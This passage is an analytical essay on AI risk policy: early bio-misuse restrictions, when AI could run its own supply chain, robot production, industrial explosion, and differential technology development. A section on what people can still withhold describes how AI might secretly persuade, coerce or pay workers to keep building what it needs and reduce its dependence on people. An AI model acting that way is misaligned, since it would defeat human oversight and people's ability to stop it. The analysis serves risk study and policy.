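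These restrictions need to be imposed early. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own machines, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Screening DNA orders would still work after people had downloaded the model, provided the screening was in place.

Official assessments give some cause for concern. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of tests, found rapid improvement in every domain it examined, including chemistry and biology, with models quickly overtaking expert baselines. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Two months later OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, although it had no definitive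 evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

"Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than AISI's result on Zero Energy, and better testing may not produce one as strong. AISI could let a model carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, but nobody can responsibly run the equivalent experiment with a virus. Evaluators have to combine knowledge tests, harmless laboratory tasks and the opinions of experts, who disagree about how much of the difficulty is knowledge and how much is practical skill. If practical skill is the main obstacle, a well-informed chatbot adds less danger than its test scores suggest. Governments may not find out which view is right until an attack happens, which is a good argument for restricting access earlier in biology than the evidence alone would justify.

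But broad restrictions could delay medical technologies that would save many lives. The Institute for Progress cites a list of achievable ones, such as vaccines for malaria and for tuberculosis in adults, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year. Delaying all of them by one month would mean 300,000 more deaths. Narrow restrictions avoid most of this harm, since few people developing a malaria vaccine need help making a virus more contagious. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests with both harmful and legitimate uses when a user looks high-risk, which leaves other users more freedom. In biology, this would require telling a vaccine researcher from someone posing as one, which a university or a DNA supplier that has checked the person's identity can do better than a chatbot.

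## Automated factories and chip production: early or late

AI systems run on chips that people make, in data centres that people power and repair. While that remains true, people can slow AI down by withholding their work, however capable AI becomes. How long this lasts depends on when AI and robots can run the factories, mines and power stations themselves, and forecasts for that range from a few years to never.

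### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, describes three thresholds that a sector can cross as machines take over its work:

- Adequacy is the first point at which output would not fall to zero if all the people disappeared.
- Parity is the first point at which losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people.
- Supremacy is the first point at which output would rise if the people left.

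Chess has passed all three thresholds, but farming, despite its machinery, has not reached even the first, adequacy. Cotra thinks yields would probably fall by well over 90% without the machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines would sit idle.

An imaginary chip factory illustrates the differences. The table gives the factory's output as a percentage of what people and AI produce together at each stage.

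| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 40 |
| Just past adequacy | 2 | 25 |
| Just past parity | 12 | 10 |
| Just past supremacy | 101 | 1 |

The two losses in a row can add up to more than 100% because people and AI depend on each other. Just past parity, the factory would lose 90% of its output without AI and 88% without people, so the staff would still have a lot of bargaining power. Adequacy matters more to anyone who wants to be able to stop AI, because a walkout after that point would severely reduce the factory's output but not close it.

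The AI Futures Model's Automated Coder roughly corresponds to parity for coding, while its Superhuman AI Researcher comes later than parity for AI research.

Cotra applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production covers chips, chip factories and their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. In early 2026, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year. The resulting AI could probably learn new skills, such as mining ore or operating a robot, from far less data than today's systems need. Production would then pass the same three thresholds as AI spread to enough places and factories built enough machines for it to control.

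*What's going on in AI?* (2026), an investor update from the AI company Elicit, puts Cotra's date for research parity at early 2030. Elicit itself guesses that automation of the whole production chain might follow in 2032. METR's later findings at Anthropic are a reason to move the research milestones earlier. They provide very little evidence about factories, so they may lengthen the gap between the two sets of milestones instead of bringing all six forward.

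A sector could reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its work to AI that could barely do it. Cotra thought AI agents left alone with AI research would probably get stuck within weeks, but would not have been totally shocked if they had already reached adequacy.

### Could AI sustain itself?

In January 2026, Cotra defined a related milestone in Planned Obsolescence, the self-sufficient AI population. This is a set of AI systems, with the chips, robots and industry they need, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human died. Production adequacy may not be enough for self-sufficiency, because a trickle of new chips might not replace the ones that wear out. AI that could run a power station but wasn't running one might not be self-sufficient either. Cotra expects that gap between ability and use to last no more than a couple of years, because people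 in the AI industry like new technology and face little regulation.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra says she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years.

Lee's doubts come partly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where Starship's small wheeled robots delivered lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere, even though they needed no major breakthrough. Lee suspects that repairs, human support and thin profits slowed their spread.

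#### Bodies and brains

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots are not very useful yet. Cotra suspects that their control systems are the main problem. Lee says their bodies are also a problem. A human hand has many touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives a good argument for Cotra's view. People have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and surgeons have operated through machines. Amputees farm and weld with a split hook, with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. If people can do skilled work with such crude equipment, better control could make simple robots far more useful.

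This doesn't answer Lee's point about durability. Those machines were worth the cost of remote control only where a person couldn't be present, so they didn't have to compete with an ordinary worker. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker would pay for itself in six weeks. But suppose its elbow motor wears out every week, one of the failures Lee worries about. The robot then does about $5,000 worth of work between breakdowns and loses money if each repair costs more than that.

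#### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. Without the thousands of specialists who know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, and AI would face the same problem.

Cotra has two replies. Companies may train AI on this knowledge while the specialists are still there, because automating their work would be profitable. Or AI may become so good at learning that it can read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee's thought experiment is a weaker objection to AI that can learn this way, but trial and error in a chip factory is slow, and mistakes could ruin expensive equipment.

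#### Who would pay for the automation

Lee questions how profitable it would be to automate a chip factory. The owner would save thousands of salaries, but the machines might not run much faster. Cotra replies that the profit would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for much of the AI industry, is already struggling to meet demand, and a shortage of trained staff makes it hard to expand elsewhere. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but he suspects that the scarce workers are the ones who can repair a machine in the middle of the night, and that most routine jobs are already automated.

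Cotra has the stronger argument on chips, since AI companies have both the money and the motive to automate that repair work. The rest of the supply chain is harder. Clara Collier, the debate's moderator, pointed out that chips depend on thousands of products whose makers have less reason to automate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to automate the production of these too, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time.

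Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of a job with cheaper specialised machines and hire people for the rest. Those people would have to be in the right places, since a worker in Taiwan can't do the last 1% of a job at a mine in Chile. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people, and thinks the number could fall to thousands well before it reaches zero. Lee thinks thousands would be far too few.

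### The state of robots

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates robot production in 2025 and how fast it had grown since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Output doubles every |
|---|---:|---:|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

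If these rates continued, there would be about 75 million humanoid robots by 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust that figure, because most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing. The growth of four-legged robots is more informative, since customers use them for inspection and security.

By August 2026, according to Binder, robots could fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. Language models could operate robot arms and fly drones. This was real progress, but robots were still far from being able to replace a motor in a chip factory.

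Denain and Rivière also asked how quickly production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. The tightest limit is the supply of precision reducers, gears that turn a motor's speed into the force needed to move a limb. A fairly basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, which are one of the main types. The world makes about three million planetary reducers a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if they are used for nothing else. New robot factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West.

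If the leap in ability came at the end of 2027, they think factories could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Lee thinks a world without human labour would need between 100 million and a billion robots. If factories made 3 million in 2031 and doubled their output every year, they would have made 93 million by the end of 2035. But if each robot lasted only a year, just the 48 million made in 2035 would still be working.

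Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore depends on faster progress than this. The leap could come very soon, robots could help build robots, or an AI population might manage with far fewer robots. Denain and Rivière leave out the effects of robots building robots and of superintelligent AI directing the work. Cotra also considers a path without ordinary robots, in which superintelligence designs tiny self-copying machines based partly on biology. Lee thinks that might take decades even with very capable AI.

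### Three feedback loops

In 2025, Forethought distinguished three feedback loops by which AI could speed up its own improvement. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms and training methods, so the same chips support more capable AI. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips and build the factories and power stations those chips require.

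The fast takeoff forecasts depend mainly on the software loop, which has the shortest delays and can run inside one company. If it starts first, a few people could gain an enormous lead before anyone outside the company noticed. The chip technology loop also needs chip designers, TSMC and the companies that supply its machines, so more firms and governments could see what was happening and refuse to cooperate. The chip production loop needs mines, power and construction on a huge scale. Rival governments could watch it from satellites, and countries with no leading AI company could still have the industry to take part.

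Wider participation doesn't guarantee a balance of power. If an automated economy doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production of an otherwise equal rival, and could use it to make weapons. Davidson and MacAskill's *When will AI transform the physical world?* considers whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. A democracy that focused only on reaching AGI first might recognize this risk late.

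### How fast an industrial explosion could run

An industrial explosion is rapid growth in physical production driven by robots and factories that build more robots and factories. Davidson and MacAskill describe three phases, in which AI first directs human workers, then autonomous factories copy themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. Forethought estimated in 2025 that robot factories could initially copy themselves about once a year with existing physical technology. Davidson and MacAskill also discuss the case for weekly doubling later on.

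Binder reached a similar figure for the first robot factories by another method. He used US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017 to calculate how fast those industries could grow if they needed no human workers and reinvested everything. Output would double roughly every year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction time. Today people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff many more factories, a limit that an automated economy could avoid by building robots to staff them.

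*The AI industrial explosion part 3*, from Binder's series, allows for methods better suited to robots and gets a maximum growth rate of 1 to 2 per year. Dividing the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, by this rate gives a doubling time of four to eight months.

These rates apply to an economy that already has robots. Binder expects that, starting from today's industry, electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Investors would compete for machinery and builders, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and more people might work in factories than now. AI able to do all human cognitive work would therefore depend on people for physical work for some years.

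Chips might slow this down further. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1* suggested that leading-edge chip production could be the main bottleneck and hard to double every year with current technology, though the same reader thought a fairly fast explosion would still be likely. Someone who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, objected that his calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That objection is fair, because the tables can't show whether robots will become reliable or whether governments will allow the construction. On the political question, Binder answers that some country would always be tempted to allow it.

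Binder and Lee may also both be right about the last few tasks. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of labour. But that economy would still stop if its people left, so an industrial explosion could come long before AI was self-sufficient.

### The missing half of the forecasts

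Forecasters have studied how capable AI will become much more than how hard particular technologies are to build. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, 2026) gives the example of Cotra's claim that a population of superhuman AI would probably develop spacecraft approaching the speed of light, or molecular nanotechnology, within a year or two. Epoch AI finds it plausible that automated research would quickly produce AI far beyond human experts, but it sees much less analysis of whether a shortage of brilliant workers is what prevents us from building such spacecraft.

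Epoch AI proposes that a few people choose one technology, state exactly what AI they assume, and estimate the time and resources it would need to build the technology. They might assume a billion AI workers, each as good as the best human experts. If those workers could build the technology in a few years, more capable ones could too. Epoch AI knows of only one public attempt, Binder's design for a minimal solar power system that abundant robot labour could double in weeks.

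Such engineering studies have sometimes correctly predicted what was possible. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. But Epoch AI admits that it picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky's equation also didn't show when spaceflight would happen, and Cotra's expectation that production will follow soon after research depends on timing.

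### What people can still withhold

While AI depends on human workers and a few chip suppliers, people have physical means of slowing or stopping it. Cutting a data centre's power stops its AI almost at once, but refusing to sell new chips only keeps the number in use from growing. If a tenth of the chips in use failed each year, 73% would still be running after three years, and better software could make them more capable. So control over chip suppliers does little to slow the software loop, though it can slow chip production a lot. The inspections in Plan A also rely on there being few suppliers.

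If AI research is automated first and factories much later, people will keep these means during the intelligence explosion, when they may need them most. That period lasts a few years in Cotra's forecasts and decades in Lee's. If robots improve faster than expected and production is automated early, people could lose these means before superintelligence exists, although they would probably see the factories being built.

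Cotra wants researchers to map the whole production chain and count each year how many people AI still depends on. This would be cheap, and governments could use the results to see where human staff matter most. They could then require people to keep control of some power stations or chip factories. Such rules would cost money, and investors could build new factories in countries without them, so governments would have to coordinate.

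The most serious objection is that AI could keep people working for it. Cotra notes that AI might persuade or coerce people into building what it needs, perhaps secretly, or control the world while still relying on people for physical tasks. The workers might not need special skills. Cotra describes people wearing cameras and earpieces while AI tells them what to do. Lee thinks this would be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

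The number of people AI needs therefore matters a great deal. It would have to win over one person in 400 worldwide if it needed 20 million people, but only one in 800,000 if it needed 10,000. It might not even have to persuade them, because power station workers already do their jobs for a salary, and most would presumably carry on unless somebody gave them a convincing reason to stop. A strike also needs many people to act together, and an AI could offer each of them more money separately to keep working.

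AI's physical dependence on people is therefore a reason to expect more time, but it is a poor substitute for making AI safe. Cotra warns against waiting until AI is self-sufficient to introduce safeguards, and suggests watching for AI systems that try to depend less on people. An unexplained order for generators or robots would be one sign.

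## Changing the order on purpose

People can try to change the order of AI transformations as well as forecast it. Forethought suggests that if one sequence would leave people better equipped for later problems, they could make it more likely by speeding up some technologies and slowing down others. This is a case of differential technology development, an idea from around 2002 that means speeding up protective or helpful technologies relative to dangerous ones.

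### From Bostrom to Buterin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on the worst technologies could be fatal. But he thought people could still influence how fast each technology developed, and perhaps in what order. For example, defences against self-copying nanomachines should be in place before many groups could build them as weapons.

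Whether a technology counts as protective depends on which danger someone has in mind. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that Bostrom's paper recommended getting superintelligence early, because it could shorten the dangerous period between the arrival of nanotechnological weapons and the arrival of defences against them. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make things worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people would now call work on it protective.

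Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues turned the idea into advice for governments and research funders in *Differential technology development* (2022). They consider a portfolio of technologies and ask how the timing of one could reduce the risk from another. A protective technology can make a dangerous one safer, as carbon capture does for a coal-fired power station. It can also limit the harm without changing the dangerous technology, or replace that technology, as solar power can replace coal. The approach requires people to anticipate what a technology will do and to be able to change its timing, and Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. They later published a peer-reviewed version as *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024).

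Vitalik Buterin, who cofounded the blockchain network Ethereum, wants defences that work without anyone having to trust the people in charge, since those people may be the source of the danger. His essay "My techno-optimism", a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (Fortune, 2023), proposed "d/acc", short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Clean indoor air and secure software fit this description, but universal surveillance doesn't, although Bostrom's paper had listed surveillance among the technologies that could reduce risk.

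*Beyond Defensive Technology* notes that Buterin also put more weight than Bostrom on speeding up defence and less on slowing down offence. AI safety researchers objected that this might work if powerful AI were 50 years away, but not if AGI were three years away and superintelligence three years after that. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin called this the most compelling criticism of his earlier essay and also proposed ways to delay AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats it as an open question whether defensive technology and light regulation would be enough. Terrorists would eventually get advanced AI too, and threats of retaliation wouldn't stop them, so people would need a working defence against each new weapon.

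### Does AI progress depend on its path?

The Institute for Progress argues that AI progress is especially path-dependent, meaning that early steps influence what comes later. Today's models are general-purpose, so people could develop them in many directions. Many dangerous abilities also have a protective counterpart, and whether the danger ever materialises may depend on which comes first. Finally, AI improves fastest where data are plentiful and progress doesn't depend on slow experiments. This last point suggests that people may be able to change the order, because supplying missing data might bring forward a defensive ability ahead of an offensive one that would otherwise have come first.

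The order of two technologies can remain open even if both are inevitable. Changing the order is therefore compatible with Bostrom's conjecture that, unless technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important ability that technology can provide. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes this conjecture as a denial of path dependence in the long run. But he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and thinks the opposite order would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

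### Three American precedents

The Institute cites three cases in which the United States changed the course of a technology. They differ in whether the policy changed the order in which technologies arrived or only the date when one arrived.

The first is nuclear secrecy. President Roosevelt classified all fission research in 1942, and Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project then probably brought the bomb forward by a decade or more. So the government sped up the dangerous technology first, and coded locks to prevent unauthorised use came only in the 1960s. The military resented the locks so much that it may have set the codes to all zeros.

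Secrecy and decades of diplomacy did slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1960 John F. Kennedy warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. Only France and China developed weapons in those years, and only four more countries have done so since, according to the Institute for Progress. The slowdown mainly changed when countries got the weapons, but it probably also allowed governments to agree a treaty against their spread before many countries had them. When the treaty was agreed in 1968, only five countries had openly tested nuclear weapons.

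The Human Genome Project comes closer to a deliberate change of order, although it put public genetic data ahead of private claims to that data, rather than one technology ahead of another. The government worried that companies would patent genetic sequences, so it paid for sequencing tools and put the results in the public domain. This helped prevent broad patents on raw sequences. The project also spent about 5% of its resources on ethical, legal and social questions, which helped secure rules against genetic discrimination in health insurance.

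Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for COVID vaccines, helped to produce an mRNA vaccine more than ten times faster than normal, but the vaccine still came after the virus had spread around the world. The order may be different in the next pandemic, because the vaccine platform already exists.

Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is a better precedent, though the Institute doesn't use it. Sandberg calls it a clear example of differential technology development, because people began building the defence before the threat existed. Building the defence first still helped in December 2026, when the threat to older cryptography came from AI instead. But the developers' task was unusually easy to define, since mathematicians could describe the quantum threat precisely years ahead.

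### Funding and datasets

Funding research is the most familiar way to change the order. Markets tend to underinvest in work whose benefits nobody can charge for, and early research in a neglected field often brings large gains. Subsidising demand can also help. The price of solar panels falls by about 20% each time the total number shipped doubles, so ten doublings cut it by about 89%. People who bought panels when they were expensive made them affordable sooner for everyone else.

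Sandberg points out that funding also has an advantage over bans, because only one funder has to agree, whereas a ban needs every laboratory to comply. If ten funders each have an independent 20% chance of recognising a good defensive project, there is an 89% chance that at least one will pay for it. But if ten laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project to be safe, there is a 40% chance that at least one will go ahead.

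Building datasets may be a cheaper way to change the order. The Institute for Progress cites some estimates that the world generates over a million times more data each year than the Internet Archive holds in public. Much of it would be useless for training AI, but government agencies and universities have unreleased scientific data. The Institute's collection of proposals includes a database of a million peptides (short chains of the units that make up proteins) to help AI find new antibiotics. A dataset like that advances a protective ability without doing much for AI research, so it is a better choice than another general archive of text.

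### Adoption and delay

A defence works only once people use it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) describes three ways to give cyber defenders an advantage in access to AI: promote access, manage it, or deny it by default. OpenAI, for example, managed access by limiting GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. Start-ups can also bring defensive tools to customers. 80,000 Hours reports that Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, launched a programme inspired by Buterin's essay.

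Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that looks for security flaws in software. According to the Institute for Progress, in 2025 it found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers had known about and were about to exploit. Defenders fixed it in time, but the attackers had still found it first. Big Sleep helped stop one attack, but it did not give defenders the ability to find such flaws before attackers had it. That would require similar agents to search most important software before attackers had agents as good.

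The last way to change the order is delay. Buterin would start with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks on the way to causing a catastrophe. This would give owners such as hospitals and power companies a reason to secure their computers. If that weren't enough, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only if three international bodies approved it every week. Their approval would cover every such chip or none, so a government couldn't quietly exempt its army.

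In Greenblatt's formula, a 90% cut in computing power with the same labour slows AI research to 0.1^0.45 = 35% of its speed. Two years at that speed would produce about eight and a half months of normal progress, a delay of about 15 months. But an approval that can't exempt armies also can't exempt defenders, so defensive work that needs AI would slow down too, though work on air filters and laws could continue. Buterin also sees a pause as temporary, because within about five years a laptop will probably be able to do what only a supercomputer can do now.

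Restrictions that some people get around can still be worth having. Nielsen compares them to the locks on a house, which don't stop a determined burglar. According to Sandberg, bans work best when a technology needs large, visible infrastructure, few people want it, and one authority can decide. Training the best models requires that kind of infrastructure but doesn't meet the other two conditions, and running a downloaded model meets none of the three.

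### Which order to aim for

In 2023, Kulveit and Hadshar suggested two target orders: automating coordination faster than the abilities that bring power, and automating alignment research faster than AI research in general. Forethought aims more broadly for other AI transformations, especially better tools for judgement and coordination, to arrive before an intelligence explosion. It would speed up changes that contribute little to progress towards superintelligence.

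Putting safety research first is difficult because automated researchers can also do capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that automation could speed up capability research more than safety research, and could also outpace human institutions. Suppose a dangerous ability is 20 months away and the safeguard against it is 24 months away. If AI doubles the speed of all research, the ability arrives after 10 months and the safeguard after 12, so the ability still comes first. The safeguard comes first only if AI speeds up the research behind it more than 1.2 times as much as the research behind the ability.

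Doubling the speed shortens the dangerous period from four months to two. But if the safeguard also needs six months of approval and installation, which AI doesn't speed up, the dangerous period falls only from ten months to eight. A government that cut those six months to three would shorten the dangerous period by more than the doubling does.

### General-purpose models

One objection is that companies build general-purpose models, which improve at many things at once. A model that learns to find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. Sandberg himself expects differential technology development to work better for simple technologies with direct effects than for general-purpose ones, whose effects are mixed and hard to foresee.

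Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* replies by proposing to leave the underlying models alone and speed up what people build with them. For example, before a model that can summarise a dispute becomes a mediator that diplomats would trust, somebody has to collect examples, write the surrounding software, test it and find users. That work could take a month or several years, depending on who funds it. The reply is good for tools of this kind but weaker for dangers that need little more than the model itself, such as help with hacking.

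The history of AI gives some further support, since abilities have not all advanced together. But nobody chose their order to make AI safer.

### Tools that also speed up the danger

Protective tools can have harmful side effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI developed for defence may also advance offence, sometimes in unpredictable ways. A tool that helps safety researchers write code or run experiments will probably help capability researchers too.

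In the example above, suppose a new tool speeds up work on the safeguard by 30% and work on the dangerous ability by 5%. The safeguard then arrives first, after 18.5 months, and the dangerous ability arrives after 19. If the tool speeds up the dangerous work by 10% instead, the dangerous ability still arrives first, after 18.2 months, which is sooner than it would have without the tool.

Side effects this small are hard to predict, and AI researchers usually adopt new software sooner than diplomats or regulators do. An early economic transformation would also help to pay for more AI research. Forethought's aim of having other changes come first therefore seems safer when those changes come from tools for negotiation or public oversight than when they come from general business agents.

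### Choosing the wrong technology

People often misjudge what a technology will do. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors let him publish the work because they saw no value in it, and American engineers then used it to develop a stealth bomber. Nielsen's example is a shield against nuclear missiles, which looks defensive but might make a country more willing to strike first if it protected that country from retaliation.

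The order is also hard to predict. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 expected robots to wire houses before AI solved a famous mathematical problem. Kulveit and Hadshar doubted that anyone could forecast the order accurately, and thought it would be more useful to get good at correcting course.

Nielsen considers giving up on long-range choices and responding only to problems that are close or well understood, but reaches no firm conclusion. Waiting would fail where the defence takes years to build, as with vaccines and new encryption. The Institute for Progress suggests a compromise for defences that will soon be much cheaper, such as mathematical proof that critical software is secure. Governments would postpone most of the spending, measure AI's progress to know when to act, and fix slow purchasing rules now. They would need to forecast only what will delay the defence, which is easier than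 forecasting the whole order.

### Private money and public programmes

Amazon plans capital spending of about $220 billion in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together that is up to $740 billion, or about $84 million an hour. One hour of that spending would cover the minimum annual budget that Fist and colleagues want for CAISI, the government's AI testing body. About 70 minutes would cover a year's funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment, which the Institute for Progress put at roughly $100 million.

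The problem is somewhat smaller than the comparison suggests. Much of the capital spending pays for data centres that serve customers, and some of it has nothing to do with AI. Defenders also benefit from the AI spending, because they can rent the resulting models instead of training their own. A defensive programme may need to pay only for the data, testing and installation that companies have no reason to provide. Governments can also redirect private money through rules. For instance, the American requirement to buy quantum-resistant equipment for national security systems gives suppliers a reason to develop it.

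These replies don't help much against a danger that the companies' spending brings closer. If that spending makes automated AI research arrive two years earlier, a few well-chosen datasets won't restore the original order. Only a slowdown or a much larger programme could do that. The Manhattan and Apollo projects probably sped up their technologies by a decade or more, but each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

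### When a few months are enough

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues that even small speed-ups could be crucial if they put a protective ability ahead of a dangerous one. This is plausible when the two are expected close together and their dates are uncertain. Suppose forecasters expect a defence to arrive six months after the attack it guards against, and the gap is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 12 months. The defence then has a 31% chance of coming first. A programme that brings the defence forward by four months raises this chance to 43%, and also delaying the attack by three months raises it to 53%.

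Speeding up the defence by the same seven months would barely change its chance of coming first if forecasters expected it four years late with the same uncertainty, because that chance would stay well below 1%. A late defence may still be worth speeding up, because people are harmed every month without it, as they were before the COVID vaccine. But a funder who wants to change the order should look for close races, and finding them takes at least a rough forecast of the gap.
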